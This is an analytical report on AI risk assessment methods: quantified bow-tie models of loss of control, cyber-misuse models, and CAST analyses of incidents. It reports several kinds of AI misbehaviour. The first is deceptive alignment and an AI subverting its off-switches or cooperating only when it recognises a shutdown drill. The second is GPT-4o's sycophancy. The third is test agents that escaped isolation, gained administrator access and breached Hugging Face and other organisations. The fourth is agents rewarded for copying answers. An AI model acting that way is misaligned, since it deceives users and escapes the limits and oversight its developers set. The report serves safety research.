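Its appendix lists every input, so a reader can redo the calculation. For deceptive alignment, the threat has a probability of 0.2. The three barriers are training the AI to accept correction, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.6, interpretability and monitoring (0.5), and alignment techniques that scale to more capable models (0.45). The probability that the threat occurs and all three barriers fail is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%.

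| Threat | Probability | PFDs of the preventive barriers | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself recursively | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.6; limits on computing power 0.4; alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Red teaming and audits 0.5; international governance 0.55; limits on computing power 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6; interpretability and monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
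| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | Oversight and value updates 0.55; interpretability and monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI subverts its off-switches | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; redundant kill switches 0.6; limits on computing power 0.4 | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 0.10 | Access control 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the paths add up to 12.4%. The published median is slightly higher because the researchers gave each input a triangular distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For deceptive alignment these are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. Some of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it, so the average draw is higher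 than that value.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are weak. The PFD of 50% to 70% for sandboxing (running the AI in an isolated environment) is based partly on informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. The appendix includes a note that no source directly gives this range, and it has similar notes on many other barriers.

Some of the sources for the inputs are estimates of the final answer. The appendix cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, both for the first threat and for the alignment barrier. The preprint then reports that its result agrees with Ord's figure, but this is little evidence for the result because the figure helped determine the inputs.

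The fifth path's threat is that the AI has subverted its off-switches, but two of the path's three barriers are off-switches. CCPS's rules don't allow a barrier's failure to be listed as a threat, and doing so here understates the risk. If the AI has already disabled the hardware failsafe and the kill switches, their PFDs should be close to 1, not 0.65 and 0.6. With that change, the path's probability rises from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the total from 12.4% to 15.9%.

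### Why the interval is so narrow

The reported interval spans only 3.1 percentage points, although many of the inputs are guesses. It is narrow mostly because each input is drawn separately. When one threat gets a high value, another usually gets a low one, and the errors partly cancel. The researchers instead describe the narrow interval as a sign of consistency and robustness. Separate draws from the published ranges give an interval of roughly 11% to 15%, close to the reported one. More simulation runs would estimate this interval more precisely but would not improve the inputs.

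Errors in these inputs probably go in the same direction. Someone who has underestimated how quickly AI will improve may have set their estimates for all six threats too low. The preprint's sensitivity analysis shows how much this matters.

| Assumption about the inputs | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| Each input varies separately (reported 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| All six threats move together, with the barriers fixed | 8.2% to 17.9% |
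| All threats and all PFDs move together | 4.3% to 30% |

The second row comes from the preprint, and the third follows from its published ranges. Both rows show extremes rather than 90% intervals, so they exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Even the third row covers only the ranges the researchers chose, and the true value of a PFD listed as 0.3 to 0.5 could be 0.8.

Barriers can also fail together. If all the barriers on a path failed whenever the most reliable one did, the probability of the deceptive alignment path would rise from 2.7% to 9%, and the sum of the six paths' probabilities would rise from 12.4% to 38%. The preprint assumes that barriers fail independently and acknowledges that it may therefore underestimate correlated failures.

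Overlap between paths would lower the total. The preprint adds the paths' probabilities because it treats the threats as mutually exclusive, but an AI could seek power and deceive its developers at the same time. If the paths are independent, the union formula gives 11.8% instead of 12.4%. If they overlapped completely, the total would be 2.7%, the probability of the most likely path. The upper ends of the six threats' ranges add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events.

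The interval also assumes that the diagram is complete, because the simulation includes only the threats drawn in it. A seventh threat of average size would add about two percentage points.

### What the severity score measures

The preprint scores the severity of each consequence from 1 to 10 and reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 for cases where humans have lost control. It concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios and prevents about three-quarters of the potential harm, which, if correct, would mean that losing control is usually a minor event.

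The formula doesn't support this. For each consequence, the researchers multiply the probability of the top event by the mitigative PFDs and the severity score, and then add the results. The 1.85 therefore already includes the 12.8%. To get a figure for a world in which humans have lost control, a reader has to divide it out:

1.85 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 14.5

This is impossible as an average on a ten-point scale. Calculating from the appendix gives about 14.1, so rounding isn't the cause.

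| Consequence | Chance it gets past its barriers, after the top event | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapses | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Society and the economy break down | 27.5% | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resources run short | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Non-human values become permanent | 39% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Humans are marginalised or go extinct | 22.75% | 10 | 2.28 |
| Failures cascade worldwide | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |

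The chances in the second column can add up to more than 100% (here, 162%) because several consequences can follow the same loss of control. The sum of the products, 14.1, is therefore the total severity for all six consequences, not the severity of a typical outcome. Dividing it by 1.62 gives the average severity of the consequences that occur, which is 8.7.

If the six consequences are independent, at least one follows a loss of control 85% of the time. On the preprint's inputs, mitigation therefore usually leaves some harm, and that harm is severe. The score of 1.85 is low mainly because the researchers multiplied by the probability of the top event. A government that relied on the score could decide that preparing for a loss of control was unnecessary, although the inputs suggest that it is necessary.

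### Cyber and biological models

Quantified models of cyberattacks can start from better data, because criminals attacked companies long before they had AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models, each for a different type of attack. They used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk without AI, then estimated how AI would change it. In each model, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

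For example, if 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million. It more than doubles because the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by half, and a test of the AI's hacking skill alone would not reveal this.

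The researchers used scores on two tests of hacking ability to estimate AI's effect. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what attackers could do with an AI at a given score, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Language models simulating experts produced estimates at larger scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were largely similar to the humans', but their estimated increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often much smaller. Their estimates were also less uncertain even though they had no better evidence, which is a reason for caution.

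Murray and colleagues avoid part of the preprint's problem by running their simulation separately for each expert and then combining the results. If one expert's estimates lead to a risk of 8% and another's to 18%, the combined result keeps both possibilities. Mixing their inputs at random would instead produce many values near 13%, which neither expert believes.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems at the time of the research increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues still advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree.

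Anterola and colleagues use public data for the total harm, starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's 2024 figure, which covers only reported losses, was $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The success probabilities, attack volumes and effects of restricting access to a model are the researchers' own illustrative values.

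They say their sources are weakest on how well a model's release conditions reduce harm. This is the most important gap for a bow-tie, because restricting a model to approved users is a barrier, and the total damage from cybercrime gives no information about that barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biological misuse. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate, so they used the model to identify what evidence was missing. The release case has a similar gap, because a developer can count dangerous answers but has no comparable record of how often such an answer leads to a pathogen.

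### Whether to quantify events without precedent

Touzet and colleagues favour quantifying at least some AI risks. Decision-makers can use the numbers to compare scenarios, find the steps where AI adds the most risk, and check estimates against later evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that thresholds need to be quantitative for developers to know when they are approaching them. It proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In such a network, an analyst could make "the validation record is false" a cause of failure in both release barriers. The developer could then measure and reduce that cause instead of guessing a value for β.

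Attaching numbers to a bow-tie lets readers check its assumptions, as the loss-of-control preprint shows. Its sensitivity analysis varied four groups of barriers and found that alignment techniques mattered most, changing the total by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. The analysis did not vary the limits on computing power, which are on three of the six paths. Moving their PFD across its published range changes the total by about 11.5%, so the analysis left out the most influential of the barriers compared here. Readers can discover this only because the researchers published their inputs.

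But this ranking also depends on judgements. Every preventive PFD ranges 0.1 either side of its central value, and a barrier gains influence just by appearing on more paths. The 11.5% describes the model and is not evidence that governments should prefer limits on computing power to alignment research.

The case against quantifying is strongest for the top event. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why methods from nuclear power don't transfer directly. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and lines, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI may also fail in ways its designers never listed. Its behaviour can change with further training, so a failure rate measured before that training may no longer apply.

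Expert opinion doesn't fill this gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose average estimates gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody added new safeguards. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Either the risks overlap heavily, the experts expected a catastrophe by late 2030, or they did not mean their percentages literally. The study describes the figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

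Wisakanto and colleagues still want numbers, but in broad bands such as orders of magnitude. A band from 3% to 30% would cover the whole range the preprint's inputs allow when they move together, and few readers would mistake it for a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn that people put too much weight on precise-looking figures, and that poor inputs to a simulation give poor outputs. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend showing several risk curves so that experts' disagreement stays visible.

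Refusing to use numbers also has drawbacks. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The early figure may have been wrong, but the episode shows that an organisation may stop calculating because it dislikes the answer. A developer with a product to launch could be tempted to do the same.

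The precision required of an estimate depends on the decision. The preprint compares its 12.8% with the one-in-a-million level below which some government departments treat a risk as negligible. Even 4.3% is 43,000 times that level, so anyone who accepts the input ranges should conclude at either end that the risk is not negligible. Choosing between two safeguards that change the total by 10.5% and 11.5% would require far better inputs.

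Developers could improve some of those inputs by testing barriers directly. If engineers ran 100 unannounced shutdown drills and 60 failed, they would know the PFD to within about ten percentage points, and they could repeat the drills after every upgrade. But the estimate would apply only to the agents and conditions in the drills. An agent that cooperated only when it recognised a drill would make the barrier look more reliable than it is.

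## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 examined as control problems

AI developers have begun to publish dated accounts of their own accidents, so analysts can now study real cases as well as hypothetical ones. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the STAMP method for investigating accidents, suits such accounts. It uses the same type of control structure as STPA, so a company that has finished an STPA could reuse that structure to start an investigation quickly, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of accident research, lists CAST among four systems methods that safety researchers have used widely since 2000.

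### How CAST differs from a search for the root cause

Investigators often look for a root cause, the one fault or mistake that started everything. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, calls this "root cause seduction". Finding a single cause gives people an illusion of control, and the search usually ends at an operator's error or a technical failure. The organisation fixes only that and later has the same accident, because the conditions that led to it are still there.

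The notes include an analysis of the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky. The crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for the aircraft. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, so a search for a root cause would probably stop at the pilots. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, analysed the crash with CAST. He started with the pilots and worked upwards, adding a controller whenever he needed one to explain why a control had not worked. For each controller he recorded its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model, and the context in which it acted. The table shows part of his analysis.

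| Controller | Unsafe control action | Mistaken belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22 | The airport chart showed the correct route | It was dark, and nobody had told them that the route differed from the chart |
| Air traffic controller | Cleared the take-off while the aircraft was waiting at the wrong runway | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | One tired person was doing two jobs |
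| Airline | Left the notice about local changes out of the crew's papers | The airport's recorded broadcast would include it | The airline was in bankruptcy |
| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway and put up only the minimum signs | Following federal guidelines was enough for safety | Its last three inspections had found full compliance |

The airline relied on the recorded broadcast to tell crews about local changes, but the air traffic controller had left some of the notices out. An investigation of only the cockpit would miss both mistakes.

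CAST investigators assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, ask why each action made sense at the time, and deliberately leave out blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, points out that courts and insurers can't leave it out, because they also need to know who was responsible and for how much. CAST also has no fixed stopping point. Nelson's map goes up to the Federal Aviation Administration, and another investigator could have continued to the politicians who set its budget.

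### A published CAST of an AI incident

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), Walsh and Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied CAST to a health-care algorithm. They first reviewed 100 incidents from a public database and found that the same seven losses and 14 hazards kept coming up. None of these were specific to AI, though Walsh and Schulker thought the unsafe control actions and the remedies might be.

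In the case study, a health system used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. It automatically enrolled those with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to doctors. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same scores, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the care were not getting it.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so their costs are low even when they are very ill. An algorithm could predict costs perfectly and still leave these patients out.

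A root-cause investigation might end with the choice of cost as the algorithm's target. Walsh and Schulker also asked why nobody had corrected it. The administrators who approved the algorithm didn't know how it worked, the engineers knew little about the medical and social context, and neither group received reports on the outcomes of its decisions. The doctors trusted the algorithm and had a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves. Walsh and Schulker say that having doctors make the final decision, an obvious reform, would work only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias.

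A retrospective study had found the disparity before the investigation began, so CAST helped to explain the problem but did not discover it. No CAST of an incident involving a language model appears to have been published, so the reading of the GPT-4o update below is original. It relies on two posts by OpenAI, and no CAST specialist has reviewed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable, which AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

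The update went through several checks before its release.

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | OpenAI mentions no failure | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version | It lacked measures that would reveal sycophancy |
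| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy |

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' remarks justified holding the update back. It released the update because the trial users had responded well. The post says only "we decided", without naming a person or committee.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

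The new version was therefore in use for about five days, and OpenAI needed the first three to recognise the problem. An instant rollback would have saved only one day. In the invented release case, slow reports also caused more delay than the rollback. Unlike the release manager in that case, OpenAI had a faster command available, which was to change the instructions.

### The component account

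The model was the part that failed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The updated model did not follow it, so the incident is not an accident in which every part worked as designed.

OpenAI traces the fault to training. The company rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on what investigators should record, cites the case as one whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

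An FMEA analyst could put most of this in one row: the model agrees too much, because the ratings reward agreement, and users get bad advice. Rebalancing the reward signals and adding a test for sycophancy would both be sensible remedies, and OpenAI said it was adding such tests to its release process. A fault tree could also represent the combined changes with an AND gate, if someone had thought of the combination.

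### The control account

The component account doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update after some of its experts had noticed something wrong. The table applies the CAST headings to two groups of controllers. OpenAI's posts don't divide the staff this way, so the division is an assumption.

| | People who trained the update | People who approved the release |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Choose reward signals that produce the intended behaviour | Release only versions that behave as the Model Spec requires |
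| Unsafe control action | Combined changes that together made the model sycophantic | Approved a full release when the model was sycophantic |
| Mistaken belief | Changes that looked good separately would be good together | Users who liked the model were better off with it |
| Context | Staff tested many small adjustments separately before combining them | The test results were good, the warnings were vague, and a problem with behaviour did not formally block a release |

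The approval was a class 2 scenario in Thomas's scheme because the feedback was incomplete. It was also partly class 1, because the testers' remarks arrived but the people in charge gave more weight to the trial.

Drawing the feedback also shows that users' approval helped both to train the model and to evaluate it. Thumbs-up ratings were one of the new reward signals in training, and OpenAI lists them among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If, for example, flattery raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 75%, the worse model would look better in an A/B test, and a trial with ten times as many users would only make the managers more confident in that result. A longer limited release, which would have helped in the invented case, would not have helped here unless OpenAI had measured something else.

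OpenAI mentions in passing that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. This work had not become part of the release process. An investigator using CAST would also ask who took part in those discussions and whether any of them could add a test. That information isn't in the posts, just as the public documents in the desk studies often lacked a named owner for a control.

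The control account is weakest at explaining the model's behavior, because even OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about why the changes had this effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* asks whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures, and this case suggests that the tools need to be supplemented with at least some experiments. OpenAI's engineers could train versions of the model that each leave out one of the changes, then compare how often those versions flatter users.

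### A short bow-tie

In a bow-tie, the hazard source is a chat service that gives personal advice to hundreds of millions of people and learns partly from their approval. The top event is the release of a sycophantic version. The threat is that new reward signals favour agreement over honest advice, and the main consequence is that a user acts on a harmful impulse the model encouraged.

| Side | Proposed barrier | Condition in April 2025 |
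|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Automated tests, with a rule that blocks the release | Did not detect sycophancy |
| Preventive | A/B test, with a decision to withhold the update | Used a measure that flattery can improve |
| Preventive | Expert testers, with a decision to withhold the update | Detected a problem, but the decision went the other way |
| Mitigative | Monitoring and new instructions for the model | In place by Sunday night |
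| Mitigative | Monitoring and a full rollback | Complete by about Tuesday |

None of the three preventive barriers was complete under the CCPS rules, because none both detected the problem and stopped the release. The third came closest. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even on qualitative evidence, which would complete the barrier if carried out.

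Readers can see more quickly from the bow-tie than from the other two accounts that OpenAI had several checks but none that would reliably stop this update. The bow-tie is less useful for explaining why. An analyst could add "managers give more weight to numbers than to testers' impressions" as an escalation factor, but would have to learn it from another source.

OpenAI reached most of these conclusions without CAST or a bow-tie. Its post covers the missing test, the vague warnings, the wrong decision and the combined changes, and its planned improvements address all four. The two methods add three points: the overlap between training and testing, the unnamed decision-maker, and the question of why earlier discussions had no effect. These are useful, but a good internal review might have found them too, and OpenAI may have addressed the last two privately.

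### Nine days to trace a breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report, as described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and by Axios (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

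| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet when they are not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents' attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
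| 19 July | Another internal alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack at least four days before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, although the exact day is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday 11 July.

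The message of 17 July is a clear example of a wrong process model. OpenAI's staff knew about the breach from the public disclosure and thought their company might be a victim. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's models were behind the breach either. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

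OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered partly by luck that they were investigating the same incident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some login credentials that it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then made the connection. No planned feedback channel linked the victim of an attack by AI agents to the developer running them. Developers could create one by agreeing to search their own records whenever a company reports such an attack.

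Better detection would have removed only part of the delay, since OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach. If the staff on call had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood the alert, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July. The decision resembles the late shutdown that both desk studies of internal AI agents had described, one of them a year earlier, but it does not confirm the studies' explanations for it. The staff may have faced pressure to finish the research, or they may have thought the activity harmless.

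The breach also caused harm during the nine days after it began. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, Axios reports. Unlike in the release case, the harm did not build up at a steady rate, because more agents kept joining. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that hundreds were using one agent's discovery within hours. A two-day limit for stopping the system, like the one in the release case, would have been far too long. Barrett and colleagues had warned that control actions with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to deal with, because people and AI systems act at different speeds.

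### Longer delays in two other cases

The Hugging Face breach came to light faster than two other incidents. OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

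| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest event |

The Medicare incident involved two delays that need different remedies. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the event, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. Better monitoring could shorten only the first delay. To shorten the second, someone at the company needs a duty to inform the victim by a set deadline, because the victim can't protect itself or check for damage until it knows.

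Hugging Face's security team detected the attack and made it public, which gave OpenAI a reason to look. A victim that doesn't notice an attack can't provide this feedback. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both revealed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's disclosure may have led others to search their records.

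Three incidents are too few to estimate an average detection delay. The sample also leaves out the longest delays because it can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

### Were these plain configuration errors?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires a theory of control. Somebody set up a test environment badly, the agents reached systems they should not have, and the remedy is to set the environment up properly. An FMEA would have a row with "isolation fails" as the failure mode and "agents reach real systems" as the effect.

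This explanation fits Anthropic's case best, since the company described the evaluations as misconfigured. A checklist, or an automatic test that tries to reach the internet before each evaluation, might have prevented the breaches with little effort. A developer should try these measures before starting a long STPA.

It fits the Hugging Face breach less well. OpenAI says that the test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, and that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. No checklist would have included that flaw, but it was still a defect in a component, so the start of this incident also supports the component account more than the interaction argument.

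The control account explains other parts of the incident. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses for public models so the evaluation could measure the agents' full hacking ability. This was reasonable for the measurement, but it left the company more dependent on isolation and monitoring. Monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, and the evaluation continued. Neither decision was a configuration error, and repairing the software flaw would not change either one.

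OpenAI's investigation also found that models had sometimes been rewarded in training after completing tasks by unintended methods, which can reinforce the behaviour. In one case, an agent was rewarded after copying the answer from the program it was supposed to recreate. The GPT-4o update had a similar flaw, since in both cases a reward signal may have encouraged behaviour that other safeguards were supposed to prevent. Closing one route out of a test environment would not remove the agents' tendency to look for another.

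In Anthropic's case, a wrong setting can explain how the breaches began, but not why three or four months passed between the first event and the disclosure. Some of that time may have been spent on careful investigation, so not all of the delay is evidence of poor feedback. If configuration was the whole problem, incidents of this type should largely stop once developers have corrected their settings. If feedback and authority were also at fault, new incidents should have different technical causes but the same late detection and slow decisions.

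### What hindsight does to the evidence

Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the warnings that mattered. Forlini quotes OpenAI's admission that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but the staff on call on 27 June did not have hindsight. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators not to stop at what people should have done, because that does not explain what they did. It also distinguishes information that was available somewhere from information that people could observe at the time.

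The value of a warning depends on how often people give the same warning when nothing is wrong. Suppose one GPT-4o update in ten is bad, and expert testers always say that a bad one feels slightly off. The table shows how likely it is that an update is bad when testers say this.

| Share of good updates that testers also call "slightly off" | Chance that an update is bad after the remark |
|---|---|
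| 5% | 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69% |
| 50% | 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18% |
| 100% | 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10% |

In the first row, managers should hold the update back. In the second, they should ask the testers what they mean, which would take a day or two. In the last row, the remark carries no information. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its posts don't include what testers thought of the others, so readers can't tell how bad the decision was when OpenAI made it. The value of the 27 June alert likewise depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

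Hindsight also limits what these incidents can show about STPA. The CAST reading of GPT-4o includes an unsafe control action that fits the event exactly, but the analyst wrote it after the event. An STPA team working in March 2025 would first have had to pick out sycophancy from the many ways a chat service can harm people. It would have had a fair chance of doing so, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and staff were discussing it. But that means OpenAI knew about the risk without STPA. It lacked a rule that turned this knowledge into a condition for release, and managers could have ignored an STPA recommendation as they had overruled the testers.

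The two desk studies are better evidence because they described a late shutdown before July 2026. But a warning that people may hesitate to stop an AI agent is general enough to fit many incidents. As with the FAA evaluation, a match is weak evidence without a count of the warnings that matched no incident.

The side-by-side trial of STPA and FMEA suggested earlier would give stronger evidence if the developer gave both teams' sealed results to an outside auditor before the system's next use. After a year, the auditor would compare both lists with the incidents and near misses from that period. The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach can no longer be used for this test, because any competent analyst now knows about them. Unpublished incidents could still be used if the analysts came from outside the company and saw only documents written before the event.

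## Who does the analysis, and who uses it

A trial of STPA against FMEA would compare the analysts as well as the methods, because what a team writes down depends on its training, its knowledge of the system and what it considers its job.

### Bow-ties drawn by product developers

For *The Perils of Agency*, published in June 2026, researchers mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built AI agents for users and had already worked on the agents' risks. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks and drew a bow-tie diagram for one that their team had tried to reduce, showing the controls the team had used.

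The table lists the most relevant controls and how many developers described each one. The last column applies the CCPS rules for barriers, which the study did not use.

| Control | Developers | Is it a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions, responses or output formats | 15 | Yes, if software outside the model enforces them |
| Checks on the agent's work, often by another language model | 14 | Only if a failed check stops the action |
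| Testing, monitoring, code review and backups | 14 | Mostly degradation controls |
| Traces, notices and source references for users | 13 | No, because the user still has to spot the problem and act |
| Filters on data going in and out | 11 | Yes |
| Limits on the data and tools an agent may use | 9 | Yes |
| Approval by a person | 7 | Yes, if the person has time to read the request |
| Time limits | 3 | Yes |

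A time limit is the simplest complete barrier in the table. A clock detects the problem, the limit determines the response, and software stops the agent. Only three developers mentioned a time limit. One access limit, which barred an agent from using Google Search after it had read a confidential sales database, closely resembles the calendar agent's blocklist.

Many of the checks and filters were themselves language models, and 17 of the 35 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. One called such a control "another point of failure". Another wrote rules into the agent's instructions and found that the agent could break them. Under CCPS's test of independence, a language model that checks a similar language model is a doubtful second barrier. Ten developers also struggled to assess their agents' risks, often because they had no reliable examples of right and wrong behaviour,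 so they would have had little basis for colouring a barrier green on a bow-tie diagram.

Responsibility was often unclear. Fifteen developers described risks that were in components other teams had built, or that they considered someone else's job. One agent relied on a tool with a vulnerability in its code. The team that owned the tool did not prioritize fixing it, so the agent's developers looked for workarounds. They could put a workaround on their own bow-tie, but the problem was in the relationship between the two teams. An STPA analyst who included both teams would have to ask who can order the repair.

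The developers' jobs also affected which risks they considered important. They prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or the client's needs, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. One developer ranked the risk of exploiting users' trust low because it was far along the product's road map. Neither a bow-tie nor an STPA corrects these priorities, because people choose the top event or the losses before the analysis begins.

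The researchers analysed only the controls. They don't report how many causes the developers listed or how many had no control, though the causes without controls would have been the most useful result for anyone trying to improve the products. Since the developers chose risks they had already tried to reduce, the diagrams can't show whether drawing a bow-tie reveals new risks. All the participants worked at one company and had experience with risk, so teams without that experience may have weaker controls.

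### Would two analysts find the same hazards?

A method is repeatable if different analysts get the same results when they apply it to the same system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that this is difficult to achieve with STPA because analysts draw the control structure from their own perspectives, and every later step depends on that structure.

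In the release case, suppose a second analyst draws the release manager and the safeguards team as one box called "the developer". This simplification is reasonable, but it hides the central flaw, which is that nobody tells the safeguards team a new version is coming. The map can't show a missing message within a box, so the analyst could fill in the rest of the grid perfectly and still not find the flaw.

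Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw different structures and find different hazards. They call this a standard property of qualitative methods, which are designed to open an analyst's judgements to inspection. This fairly defends publishing the analysis, since a reader who sees the single box can object to it. But a developer that commissions only one analysis doesn't know how much a second would have added.

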